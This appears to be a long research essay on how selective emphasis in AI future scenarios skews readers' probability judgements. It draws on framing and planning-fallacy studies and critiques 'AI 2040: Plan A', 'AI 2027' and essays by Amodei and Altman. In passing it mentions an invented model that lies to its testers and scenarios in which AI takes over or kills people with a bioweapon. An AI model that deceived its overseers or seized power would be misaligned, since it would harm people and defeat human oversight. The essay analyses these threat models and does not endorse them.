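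Researchers could test whether details must supply a cause to make an outcome seem more probable by giving a third group the cures and an equally long list of details that don't explain them. All the groups would have to answer in the same format. According to the post, rewording a question in an earlier survey by the institute changed people's estimates of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

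## How can the choice of developments to highlight make a good outcome seem likelier?

Selective emphasis can make a good outcome seem more likely even if the author writes nothing false. It works on readers who take the chosen developments as a fair sample of what has happened or could happen. It may also work on readers who know the selection is one-sided. In one experiment, hopeful and gloomy stories swayed people who knew that researchers had told the writers which kind to write.

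### Leaving things out is different from rewording them

Suppose an AI company runs 100 safety tests on a new model, and the model breaks the rules in ten. The model also helps chemists find a better battery. If the company announces that the model broke the rules in only two tests, the announcement is false. If it announces that the model followed the rules in 90% of tests, it has described the 10% failure rate in more favorable terms. If it publishes six paragraphs about the battery and doesn't mention the tests, every sentence may be true, but readers will still be misled.

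An auditor with the test records can expose the false figure, and any reader can undo the rewording by subtracting 90 from 100. The battery announcement is harder to correct because it contains no error, and someone who has never heard of the tests has no reason to ask about them.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes two kinds of framing effect. An equivalency framing effect occurs when logically equivalent descriptions lead people to different preferences. An emphasis framing effect occurs when a speaker stresses some of the relevant considerations and people then base their opinions on those.

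In their best-known example of rewording, Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups the same options for responding to a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. In the first group, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving all 600. The second group's options were described in terms of deaths, and 78% chose a one-third chance that nobody would die over 400 certain deaths.

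When Druckman repeated the experiment with students, 68% chose the certain programme in the "saved" version and 24% in the "die" version. He then labelled the certain programme with the student's own political party and the gamble with the opposing party. The shares became 74% and 59%, so the gap shrank from 44 percentage points to 15. Wording apparently matters less when people have another basis for choosing.

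Nelson, Clawson and Oxley tested the effect of emphasis in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*. They showed people one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free speech story were more tolerant of the Klan. The choice of story also affected how important viewers thought public order was. A second experiment, using a simulated electronic news service, had the same result.

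Druckman argues that a change like this needn't be a mistake, because a viewer who hadn't thought about public order may reasonably decide that it matters. But those viewers were judging what a town should allow, while the reader of a scenario is judging what will happen. The chance of a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2035 doesn't depend on how many paragraphs an author gives it, so emphasis should change a reader's forecast only if the reader learns something new from it.

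Emphasis can also backfire. Druckman describes a study in which people read a news article that blamed the 1992 Los Angeles riots on the individuals involved. Readers without racial prejudice rejected this explanation and became more liberal on race and welfare. A very optimistic AI scenario might similarly increase the concern of a reader who is already worried.

### Three good developments out of ten

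A small calculation shows how much the author's method of choosing should matter to a reader. All the figures are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks AI is equally likely to be on a course that ends well for people or on one that doesn't. Ten developments occur in a year, such as a new law, a failed safety test or a medical discovery. Each has a 70% chance of being good if AI is on the good course and a 40% chance if it isn't, so even a year on the bad course usually includes about four good developments. An author describes three of the ten, and all three are good.

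One reader assumes that the author picked the three developments at random. The chance of drawing three good ones is 0.7³ = 0.343 on a favourable trajectory and 0.4³ = 0.064 otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 0.343/0.064, or about 5.4, so this reader's confidence in a favourable trajectory rises from 50% to about 84%.

Another reader knows that the author always reports three good developments if the year has at least three. The article then shows only that the year didn't have fewer than three, and that is likely in either case:

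P(at least 3 good | favourable) = 1 − (0.3¹⁰ + 10 × 0.7 × 0.3⁹ + 45 × 0.7² × 0.3⁸) ≈ 0.998

P(at least 3 good | otherwise) = 1 − (0.6¹⁰ + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ + 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸) ≈ 0.833

The ratio is about 1.2, and this reader's confidence rises only to about 55%. Both readers have read the same three true statements.

A third reader knows that the author had room for all ten developments and would have reported every good one, so the seven missing developments must be bad. A bad development has a 30% chance on a favourable trajectory and a 60% chance otherwise, so each one halves the odds of a favourable trajectory. The ratio is 5.4 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.04, and confidence falls to 4%.

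The economist Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of inference in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In one of the paper's models, buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product, because he would have shared good news. In *Essays on Communication in Game Theory*, Honryo (2012) studies a persuader who has a fixed number of favourable and unfavourable pieces of evidence and reveals them at most one at a time.

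Readers of AI scenarios can seldom reason as confidently as Milgrom's buyers. They don't know how many developments the author considered, and an author may leave one out because it is dull or the text is already too long. They are therefore usually more like the 55% reader than the 4% reader.

The same calculation works for a gloomy author who reports three bad developments:

| What the reader believes about the author | Confidence after three good developments | Confidence after three bad ones |
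|---|---|---|
| Picked them at random | 84% | 11% |
| Equally likely to have picked at random or hunted for them | 60% | 35% |
| Would report three of that kind whenever they exist | 55% | 38% |
| Would report every one of that kind | 4% | 86% |

Most of the effect disappears if readers even slightly suspect that the author chose developments because they were good. Authors who look for three good developments nearly always find them, while random picks seldom produce three, so an article with three good developments probably came from an author who was looking for them. In the last row, the bad news is reassuring because an author who reports every bad development and finds only three has shown that the other seven were good.

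Even selected evidence is informative. If an author looks for good developments and finds seven among ten, a reader who knows about the selection should still be about 92% confident that the course is good, because a bad course seldom produces that many.

The calculation applies only to events that have happened, such as the test results and laws an author cites to support a scenario. A competent author can invent three good future events whatever course AI is on, so the ratio for invented events is close to 1. Scenarios mix real and invented events, often in the same paragraph, and a reader may mistakenly count a fictional treaty of 2030 as evidence alongside a real law of 2026.

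### Where a hopeful story tilts

Here is a scenario invented as an illustration. In 2028 an AI system designs a drug that stops Alzheimer's disease, and other systems make clean energy cheap. A leading company discovers that its newest model has been lying to testers, and engineers fix the problem in six weeks. In 2030 the United States and China sign a treaty on AI safety. The story ends in 2035, when a retired teacher whom the drug saved from dementia takes her granddaughter sailing.

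Suppose the author writes 1,500 words about the drug and the cheap energy and 60 about the lying model. The reader comes away with a dozen images of benefits and one of danger. People tend to judge an outcome more likely when they see a list of the ways it could happen, so the extra space makes the benefits seem likelier, even if the author never claims that they are likely.

The lying model is a setback that makes the story look balanced, but the engineers fix it, as they fix every other setback. If the full story has five such setbacks and each independently has a 75% chance of being fixed, the chance that all five are fixed is only about 24%. A reader may conclude from the five recoveries that setbacks in this world are easy to fix, but the only evidence for that is the author's choice to write them that way.

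People in the story also behave well whenever the good outcome depends on it. The company admits that its model lied, even though this costs it money, and both governments keep to the treaty. Nobody who would profit from cheating tries to cheat. A writer can also make a bad outcome seem likelier by portraying every chief executive as reckless and every regulator as slow.

The story could have gone another way at the treaty, and the author doesn't say how likely the treaty was. Suppose it has a 15% chance, and the chance of a good ending is 80% with the treaty and 30% without it. The overall chance of a good ending is then 0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 30%, or about 38%. Readers who remember the hopeful years after 2030 but forget how unlikely the treaty was will think the chance is closer to 80%.

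Finally, the sailing trip takes up a page, while the hardest step in the story, agreeing on the treaty, gets one sentence, something like "after difficult negotiations, both sides accepted inspections." Most people can picture a boat much more easily than an inspection regime, and events that are easy to picture tend to seem more likely.

An author can emphasize favorable developments in good faith. Someone who recommends a treaty has good reason to describe it working, and a story that gave each event space in proportion to its probability would be very hard to read. The emphasis becomes a problem when readers use the story to judge how likely the good ending is.

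### Plans, setbacks and other people's tax returns

People select hopeful developments in their own plans, too. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. They imagined the steps of their plan instead of asking how long similar tasks had taken before, and they explained their past experience in ways that made it seem less relevant. *Backward planning*, a later paper, describes such imagined plans as idealized and oversimplified, and attributes part of their hopefulness to people planning for success.

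A natural remedy would be to have people imagine things going badly. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues tried this in several experiments, reported in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000). In the first, 78 students each wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic story about how they would complete an assignment due within three weeks, then predicted when they would actually finish.

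| Story | Problems mentioned | Finish in the story | Real prediction | Actual finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.1 | 2.4 days early | 1.5 days early | 0.5 days late |
| Realistic | 0.5 | 1.4 days early | 1.1 days early | 0.3 days early |
| Worst case | 5.9 | 0.7 days late | 1.4 days early | 0.1 days early |

The realistic stories were much more like the best cases than the worst cases. Students who wrote a worst case described about six problems and a late finish, but still predicted that they would finish early. In the end, 20% of students missed the deadline, though none had expected to.

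In the second experiment, students wrote three different stories each, and only the date in the first had a clear statistical link to their real prediction. Among students whose finishing dates the researchers could obtain, the work was finished 1.8 days early on average in the first stories and 0.9 days early in the third. These students actually finished 1.0 days early on average, close to the date in the third stories, which they seem to have disregarded when making their predictions.

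The students might have dismissed the worst cases because they were far-fetched, so a later experiment asked people to write plausible or implausible stories about filing their tax returns. People who wrote a plausible optimistic story predicted they would file earlier than those who wrote an implausible one. Plausibility made no such difference for pessimistic stories.

The last experiment is the most relevant to readers of scenarios. Newby-Clark and colleagues gave each of 98 other students one of the tax stories and asked when its writer had really filed. In the hopeful stories, the writer posted the return on 2 April, 28 days before the Canadian deadline. In the gloomy ones, the writer posted it on deadline day. The readers also saw the writer's instructions, so they knew the researchers had chosen the date and the mood.

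Readers of hopeful stories guessed that the writer had filed 21.6 days before the deadline, on average, while readers of gloomy stories guessed 6.4 days. The researchers had assigned the moods at random, so a story's mood was almost no evidence of when its writer would file. In the cases the researchers could check, readers of hopeful stories guessed 20.4 days when the writers had filed 10.9 days early, and readers of gloomy stories guessed 6.1 days when the writers had filed 13.4 days early.

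These readers knew what the 55% reader in the earlier calculation knew, but they behaved more like the 84% reader. Even when they knew that the writer had tried to make the story implausible, readers of hopeful and gloomy stories differed by more than nine days. This suggests that a note at the front of a scenario saying the authors deliberately chose a hopeful path may not stop readers from expecting that path.

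Most readers of AI scenarios resemble the people guessing about someone else's tax return. They didn't write the story and have little control over the outcome, so both optimistic and pessimistic scenarios should influence them. Executives and officials may be more like the students with assignments. Newby-Clark and colleagues think the students ignored bad scenarios partly because they believed they could overcome any obstacle. Someone who runs an AI company could easily feel the same way about a scenario in which the company loses control of its model.

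Discussing a forecast with colleagues may not make it less optimistic. In *Collaborative planning and prediction*, a set of studies of group projects, predictions made in group discussion were more optimistic than those people made alone, because the discussion focused on what would help the project succeed.

A tax return is a familiar task with a known deadline, unlike the development of superintelligence. None of these experiments measured how reading a favourable AI scenario affects people's probability estimates, so the nine or fifteen days can't be converted into percentage points for AI. The direction of the effect seems more likely to carry over than its size.

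### When the tilt runs toward disaster

Climate scientists have long argued about RCP8.5, a pessimistic scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions keep rising through most of this century. Many studies called it "business as usual", which sounds like a forecast of what will happen if governments do nothing new. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that the label was misleading and that the scenario was an unlikely, high-risk future. Reaching it would take about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100.

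Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of the pathway. They said the pathway was still useful for studying risks up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that energy forecasts already showed future fossil-fuel emissions well below it.

Each side has a point, because they were partly discussing different periods. As with *The Limits to Growth*, a close match in the early years is weak evidence of which pathway the world will follow once the pathways diverge. A study of flooding under RCP8.5 can accurately describe what would happen in that world, and an engineer designing a sea wall has good reason to read it. But the pathway's label makes a severe test look like a prediction. An AI scenario in which every safety measure fails would mislead in the same way if its author called it the default path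 without arguing that it was the most likely.

Highlighting bad developments may also influence readers more than highlighting good ones. The Brookings paper on futurists points out that people give potential losses more weight than potential gains, so fear tends to override hope. It blames part of the American alarm over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction on the "one percent doctrine", under which officials had to treat a threat with a 1% chance of being real as a certainty. It also argues that the story of a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips has drawn attention away from more likely AI dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power.

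### What members of the public made of five AI scenarios

The British Government Office for Science asked members of the public to discuss its first set of AI scenarios before publishing them. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes two rounds of workshops that the research company Thinks ran with 32 people in three locations, first in person and then online. None of the scenarios was largely favourable. The organizers told participants this at the start and reminded them throughout that better futures were still plausible.

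Participants found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, which they struggled to grasp and value. They worried most about crime and about disruption, such as mass unemployment, that would hurt some people more than others. They mentioned opportunities such as medical advances and higher productivity, but in several scenarios they felt that the risks outweighed the opportunities.

| Scenario | How plausible participants found it |
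|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely plausible; some said it was "already starting to happen" |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Inevitable, along with the public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat plausible if the government regulates badly |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Mixed views |
| AI Disappoints | Divided between memories of past hype and faith in "the next big thing" |

The first two scenarios contradict each other. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, anyone can get powerful and unsafe open models, while in AI Disrupts the Workforce a few companies control access to systems with the highest safety score in the set. Participants may have judged each scenario by its main idea, such as job losses, and ignored the rest.

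Participants liked the AI Disappoints scenario best because it didn't frighten them. One said that in it "society is still here, and jobs are still here". None of the scenarios had a good outcome, so a future in which the technology mostly fails looked like one.

GO-Science thinks the gloomy scenarios probably contributed to the gloomy mood, but participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any of them. The workshops had 32 participants, no comparison group and no probabilities, so their results can't separate the scenarios' effect from what people already believed. GO-Science says that it ran the exercise faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked.

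If opportunities really are harder to picture, a well-written favourable scenario could have a large effect because it would give readers images they lack. It could also fail because readers still can't picture the outcome, just as students discounted a disease whose symptoms they couldn't imagine. A sixth scenario in which AI went well would have given some indication of which is more likely, but the participants never saw one.

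## What do published AI scenarios highlight, and what do they leave out?

Several writers have published the kind of favourable scenario that the workshops lacked. The most detailed is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026. Readers can ask the same questions of hopeful and gloomy scenarios: which events get the most space, which actors make mistakes, what the authors assume and what they predict, and whether they give odds.

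### What happens in Plan A

*What Is AI 2040?*, a guide from a Japanese consulting firm, describes a scenario in which Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election (Hamamoto, 2026). In 2029 the president proposes that the United States and China stop racing to superintelligence, and China agrees. Companies declare which AI chips they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. All new training stops while both sides fit devices that can detect it. By the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power, and most of the world has joined the deal.

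Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow AI down whenever safety requires it, make almost all AI research public, let dozens of companies in many countries catch up, and prefer progress that they can undo. They therefore favour bigger data centres over better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

The two countries also put new data centres where the other could easily reach them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each side stands to lose its machines. The scenario's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction", after the Cold War nuclear doctrine.

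In this scenario, the economy grows rapidly, by about 50% in 2032 alone. Fees on computing power and robots pay for a Citizen's Dividend, which gives every American adult $45,000 that year and about $1 million in 2035. By 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and governments hold it at that level while researchers work on alignment. In 2040 people start handing so many institutions over to AIs that humans could no longer shut everything down, and a careful advance to superintelligence begins.

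Plan A explains its hardest steps in far more detail than the invented story about Alzheimer's disease did. For example, it describes how inspectors would find the chips, starting with companies that have bought at least $100 million worth. It assumes that about 1% of sales can't be traced, that satellite pictures reveal half of the missing chips, and that governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. Readers who doubt this step can therefore dispute specific assumptions.

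### Who gets to make mistakes?

The scenario devotes much less effort to why the United States would choose the plan. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but isn't one of its six named authors, describes the premise in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, America has extra foresight and "makes only good choices", while all others behave naturally and try to thwart America when doing so benefits them.

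This is a reasonable way to test a policy against selfish rivals. For example, the scenario assumes that China cheats by hiding some chips and using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. By the scenario's calculations, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way, so the deal has to achieve its aims before then.

America faces no such test. Alexander concedes that readers may wonder where the political will comes from in the 2030s, even if brilliant AIs have made every problem solvable. He says the team's "excuse" is that trustworthy AI forecasters will persuade voters and politicians to choose well. He calls the middle of the story the team's "pleasant fantasy".

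Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't just assume the political change the policy depends on. In America, private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Friedman thinks AI 2040 gives America China's control over industry and China America's transparency. He also thinks it underrates third parties such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which would want something in return for their help.

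His objection matters more to readers deciding whether to campaign for the deal, because they also need to know what happens when a distracted government adopts half of it. Readers who only want to know whether the deal would work under a determined American government can accept a wise America as a premise. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, says the plan holds up fairly well under partial or clumsy implementation, but the story doesn't show this.

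The premise also affects how the alternatives look. The scenario includes four other plans at the 2029 fork. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme. In Plan C, the leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety, and in Plan D everyone races. Plan S is an indefinite halt. American leaders in Plans B, C and D give in to pressure, escalate or cut corners, much as one would expect. A reader who compares only the stories is therefore comparing Plan A under leaders who behave unusually well with Plans B, C and D under leaders who behave as usual.

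### Recommended, predicted, or neither

In principle, a recommended plan is easy enough to distinguish from its predicted effects, but many events in the story are neither.

| Event in the story | What the authors or Alexander say about it |
|---|---|
| The United States proposes a deal in 2029 | Recommended, but not expected |
| China accepts | Meant to be believable once America makes the offer |
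| The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 | Predicted, though the authors are unsure of the figures |
| Americans receive far larger dividends than anyone else | "A concession to political reality", which the authors don't consider fair |
| The deal with China comes before serious regulation at home | In August 2026 the team wrote that the reverse order may be better |
| Superintelligence follows soon after the handover in 2040 | "Just for narrative flow", according to Alexander |

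The last row concerns the year in the title. Alexander thinks people should let the AIs take until 2100 if they want that long to be sure they have solved everything. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Thezvi (2026) writes that he and the authors would prefer a slower handover than the one in the story. So 2040 is not the date the authors want, though the title makes that an easy mistake, as the title of *AI 2027* did.

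Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped improve the drafts, calls the scenario an "optimistic forecast". He complains that readers can't tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism, and he wanted the dates removed. Thezvi disagrees about the dates because he thinks critics would have mocked a plan without any, but he reports that many readers had the same trouble as Ngo. Larsen, the scenario's lead author, answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement that shows which parts are aspirational and which are realistic.

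Supplements help only the people who open them, and even a careful reader can misread them. The first version of Hamamoto's guide, written in July, gave 42% as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success. He corrected this in October after rereading the supplements. The 42% is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States attempts Plan A from early 2029. The team puts the chance that Plan A happens at all at only 3% to 15%. If it is 9%, the chance of reaching a great future by this route is 0.09 × 42%, or about 4%, so the original mistake made that outcome look about eleven times as likely.

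Most people will read less than Hamamoto did. Thezvi lists the five points he expects people will still mention in conversation, none of which gives a probability: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor the chips, threaten each other's data centres, and expect rapid change anyway.

### The odds the authors give

Unlike most writers of hopeful scenarios, the authors state odds. The table shows these odds as Hamamoto reports them. The first column of figures gives the range across five authors, and the other two give Lifland's own estimates. C+ is a version of Plan C with domestic regulation.

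| Plan | Chance it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: regulate at home | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: spend the lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

All five think Plan D is the most likely. Multiplying the midpoint of each plan's probability range by Lifland's estimated chance of a great future under that plan, then adding the results, gives about an 18% chance overall, with Plan A contributing four points. These plans cover about 90% of the possibilities, so even if the rest always ended well, the total would be only about 28%. The sum mixes several people's guesses, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise figures. But a reader who finishes the story thinking the future will probably be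 great is more optimistic than its authors are.

Lifland's figures also correct some of the imbalance between the stories, because they are medians across better and worse ways of carrying out each plan. By his estimate, even an attempt at Plan A has a 28% chance of ending in a takeover. In the story itself, the plan works "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time," and according to the plan's FAQ, even a good implementation would still carry significant existential risk.

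The deal could also break down, a possibility that one supplement covers. Friedman reports that the authors give the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that it lasts the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 is 0.52^1.1, or about 49%. Roughly half of the futures in which the two countries reach a deal would therefore diverge from the story before it ends.

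This bears on Plan A's case against Plan S. Plan A is sympathetic to a halt and says it might even be better than its own deal, but expects that a halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". On those numbers, Plan A's deal is about as fragile. The main difference is that the deal would give researchers stronger AIs to study and work with before a collapse, so the race would resume with more safety work done than after a halt. Nate Soares of MIRI takes the other side, according to thezvi. He doubts that Plan A would work as written and hopes that attempting it would produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a halt.

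The publication as a whole is hard to call one-sided, because it includes rival plans, disagreements among its authors and a supplement on hidden chips. The story alone, in which the deal simply holds, is easier to criticize on those grounds.

### Two assumptions that favour the plan

The scenario sets 2030 as the year AI would fully automate AI research if nobody intervened, so the president's offer in 2029 arrives just in time. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he saw about a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028, and the team's November forecasts were earlier still. If those forecasts are right, the offer probably comes too late.

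The second assumption is that superintelligence is coming. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, pointed out that every path in *AI 2040* reaches superintelligence by 2040 unless people make an enormous effort to stop it. None of the five plans is meant for the world Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which AI stays an ordinary technology. Thezvi, who thinks superintelligence is likely, agrees that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050.

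The omission is understandable in a document about surviving superintelligence, but it matters to a government that doesn't know which world it is in, because the controls on chips and research would have downsides in both. Buterin, who is unsure himself, suggested that the two camps agree beforehand on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Thezvi likes the idea but doubts anyone would honour the agreement.

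### Growth, fairy tales and long odds

The economics of Plan A drew the sharpest criticism. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) proposes that a scenario that is absurd in one thing is absurd in everything, a rule adapted from an old courtroom maxim about lying witnesses. His main example is growth. At its usual 3% a year, the American economy takes about 14 years to grow by 50%, but in Plan A it grows that much in one year. Pethokoukis thinks even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. He also doubts that people would accept an employment rate of 12%.

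His rule is too strict. A witness who lies about one thing gives a jury reason to suspect other lies, but errors in an economic model are little evidence about whether inspectors can count chips. Rapid growth is incidental to the claim that the deal could be verified, but closer to necessary for the claim that voters would accept a slowdown, because the dividend is what most of them get in return. Alexander argues that the plan can satisfy both worried and impatient people because powerful AI creates such a large surplus. If growth reached 5% instead of 50%, the inspections would work just as well, but political support would be harder to win.

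The jobs figure raises a different problem, which is that people may disagree about whether Plan A is a good outcome. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, put the share of Americans in paid work at 8% by the mid-2030s. They describe the period as "bewildering, materially abundant, and socially chaotic all at once". Some participants in the British workshops preferred the scenario in which AI disappoints because it still had jobs, so they might not see Plan A as the favourable one.

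Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. That description fits the American side much better than the Chinese side. China is expected to accept partly out of self-interest, since it is losing the race and an enforced tie would help it. The plan also includes inspections and exposed data centres because neither government trusts the other.

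Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, first thought, as many readers probably did, that "too many low probability things have to go right". He then decided that he had mistaken a hard problem for an unrealistic plan. Multiplying the probabilities of each step is the right way to judge a forecast, but a plan with a 5% chance of adoption can still be worth pursuing if the effort raises that chance and the alternatives are worse. A less ambitious plan might still gain more for the same effort. Tyler John, who is working on verification technology and had the same first reaction, still wants "more nimble plans".

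In its main reply to these criticisms, the AI Futures Project asks critics to compare Plan A with the best existing plans, not with "some hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody has to make hard choices. The request is fair, though Alexander's own phrase for the middle of Plan A makes it a little awkward. Friedman, for instance, prefers a gradual approach that starts with narrow obligations and limited inspections, but nobody has yet had to write a scenario showing how that approach would handle an AI that can automate its own research.

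One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objected that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes before one side destroys the other's most valuable investments, and asked whether the plan was "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". An author replied for the AI Futures Project that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better arrangement that someone proposed. This offer is generous but weaker as an answer to the objection, because the plan lacks a procedure whether or not the critic can supply one.

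The day after publication, Larsen (2026) listed the parts of *Plan A* that he wanted other people to improve. The team had conflicting intuitions about secret AI projects and was especially unsure about American domestic politics, where Friedman's criticism is strongest. Larsen also asked for equally detailed scenarios of rival plans, including a halt, a version that starts with domestic regulation, and a single international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Until other people write them, readers have to compare *Plan A* with alternatives that his team sketched.

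### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* splits into two endings when a committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, a superintelligence kills people with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, as Pethokoukis quotes it, a superintelligence obeys a committee of company leaders and officials, and a new age begins that is "unimaginably amazing in almost every way".

The second ending of *AI 2027* leaves open who rules. It notes that the committee could use loyal AIs to stay in power, but then moves on to the wonderful things that follow. The AI Futures Project has since described the scenario in gloomier terms, summarizing it on the front page of *AI 2040* as a prediction that the race would end in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Many readers saw one ending as a catastrophe and the other as a rescue, but this summary presents both as failures.

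Plan A makes it possible to put rough odds on the endings after the fact, because it refers readers of Plan C to the slowdown ending and readers of Plan D to the race ending. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover under Plan C at about 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. Larsen and Kokotajlo therefore expect the hopeful choice to end badly more often than not. By their estimate, the slowdown ending shows the luckier minority of cases, but it is written in a confident tone that gives readers no sign of this. Thezvi compares it to "a hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

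*AI 2027* has also drawn criticism for its gloomy ending. Semafor writes that the AI safety movement has so far used fear as a motivator, and cites the scenario as a clear example. When Semafor suggested that optimism might be more persuasive, Kokotajlo answered that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he expected to annoy people through clumsy framing.

His intention doesn't determine how the ending affects readers. The bioweapon is the part people repeat, but it is incidental to the claim that people could lose control of AI, which would be just as true if the AIs left everyone alive and powerless. Still, the authors thought the race ending was the likelier of the two, so telling it in full wasn't disproportionate by their own estimate. The hopeful ending gets more space than its probability warrants. A critic who thinks extinction unlikely disagrees with the authors'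 odds, and toning down the last scene wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

### Two essays by chief executives

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both written essays about how AI could go well. Each essay describes a course of events over the coming years, though not as a story with characters, and their companies are trying to bring those events about.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", from October 2024, Amodei says openly that he is describing the world if everything goes right, and that he usually writes about risks. He had avoided writing about AI's benefits partly because AI companies can sound like propagandists when they discuss them. He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks people need hope as well as fear.

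He gives few numerical odds, but his confidence varies by subject. He is most confident about biology, where he thinks AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He is less sure that the benefits will reach poor countries, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy and peace. He also discusses what would slow progress, such as clinical trials and experiments that take a fixed amount of time. Institutions can fail in his account, and some of the good outcomes depend on people fighting for them. He mostly leaves out how developers make such powerful systems safe, because he assumes that they do.

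Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, has no such warning at the top. He writes that the takeoff has already started, and he expects systems that can produce new insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. Readers can check both predictions. He spends little time on the difficulties. He says that whole classes of jobs will disappear, then adds in the same sentence that the world will be getting richer so fast that new policies become possible. His suggested path puts solving alignment before spreading superintelligence widely, but he doesn't say how likely a solution is or what happens without one.

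Taken at face value, Amodei's essay claims that the benefits could be as large as he describes if developers and governments avoid the dangers. Altman's essay reads more like a description of what is coming. The experiments with tax returns suggest that Amodei's warning may protect readers less than he would hope, since people who knew that a story was deliberately cheerful still leaned toward it. Critics can still use the warning to identify which claim to test.

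Both men run companies that need investors, employees and tolerant regulators, and predicting a bright future helps with all three. As with other selected evidence, readers can infer little from the essays' publication about whether AI is on a favourable trajectory, though either essay could still be true. Statements against the writer's interest, such as Amodei's doubts about democracy, deserve more weight. The same test applies to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that relies mainly on one fund and one large donor and would matter less if people stopped worrying about superintelligence. Its admission that its own plan could easily fail deserves more weight than its claim that the race will end badly.

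The hopeful texts also tend to leave hard political questions to AIs. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes this as common among people who want to develop AI without constraints. In their optimistic account, AGI does so much intellectual work so quickly that new answers to questions of government become possible. Plan A calls for plenty of constraints, yet it too has AIs at the level of top experts spend the late 2030s solving alignment and most other problems. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one author conceded that making AIs philosophically competent enough for the later stages may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, says the story probably makes the future more understandable and relatable than it will be. A dividend cheque or an inspector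 at a gate is much easier to describe than how people would know they could trust an AI cleverer than they are.

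## Which ways of writing and reading scenarios reduce these errors?

Explaining a second plausible outcome has the best support of the remedies psychologists have tested. Giving people several ready-made scenarios has a mixed record, and in one experiment it made their forecasts worse. The experiments covered topics such as product sales, football matches and freight routes, and none appears to have tested these remedies on readers of AI scenarios.

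### Several scenarios in place of one

Picturing several futures should make a forecaster less sure of any one of them. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested this by asking MBA students for confidence ranges, the low and high figures they expected to contain the true value. Most people make these ranges too narrow, but the students gave wider ones after using scenarios, for quantities such as profit margins and market share. Schoemaker suggested that scenario planning works by using one bias to offset another. Detail makes each future seem more likely than it is, and believing too much in several futures counteracts believing too much in one.

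That experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges without any scenarios. In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 people one scenario, two or none, then asked for forecasts covering the next 50 years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and two conflicting scenarios left them no less confident than one. But the number and type of scenarios affected a separate measure of how uncertain people felt, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to.

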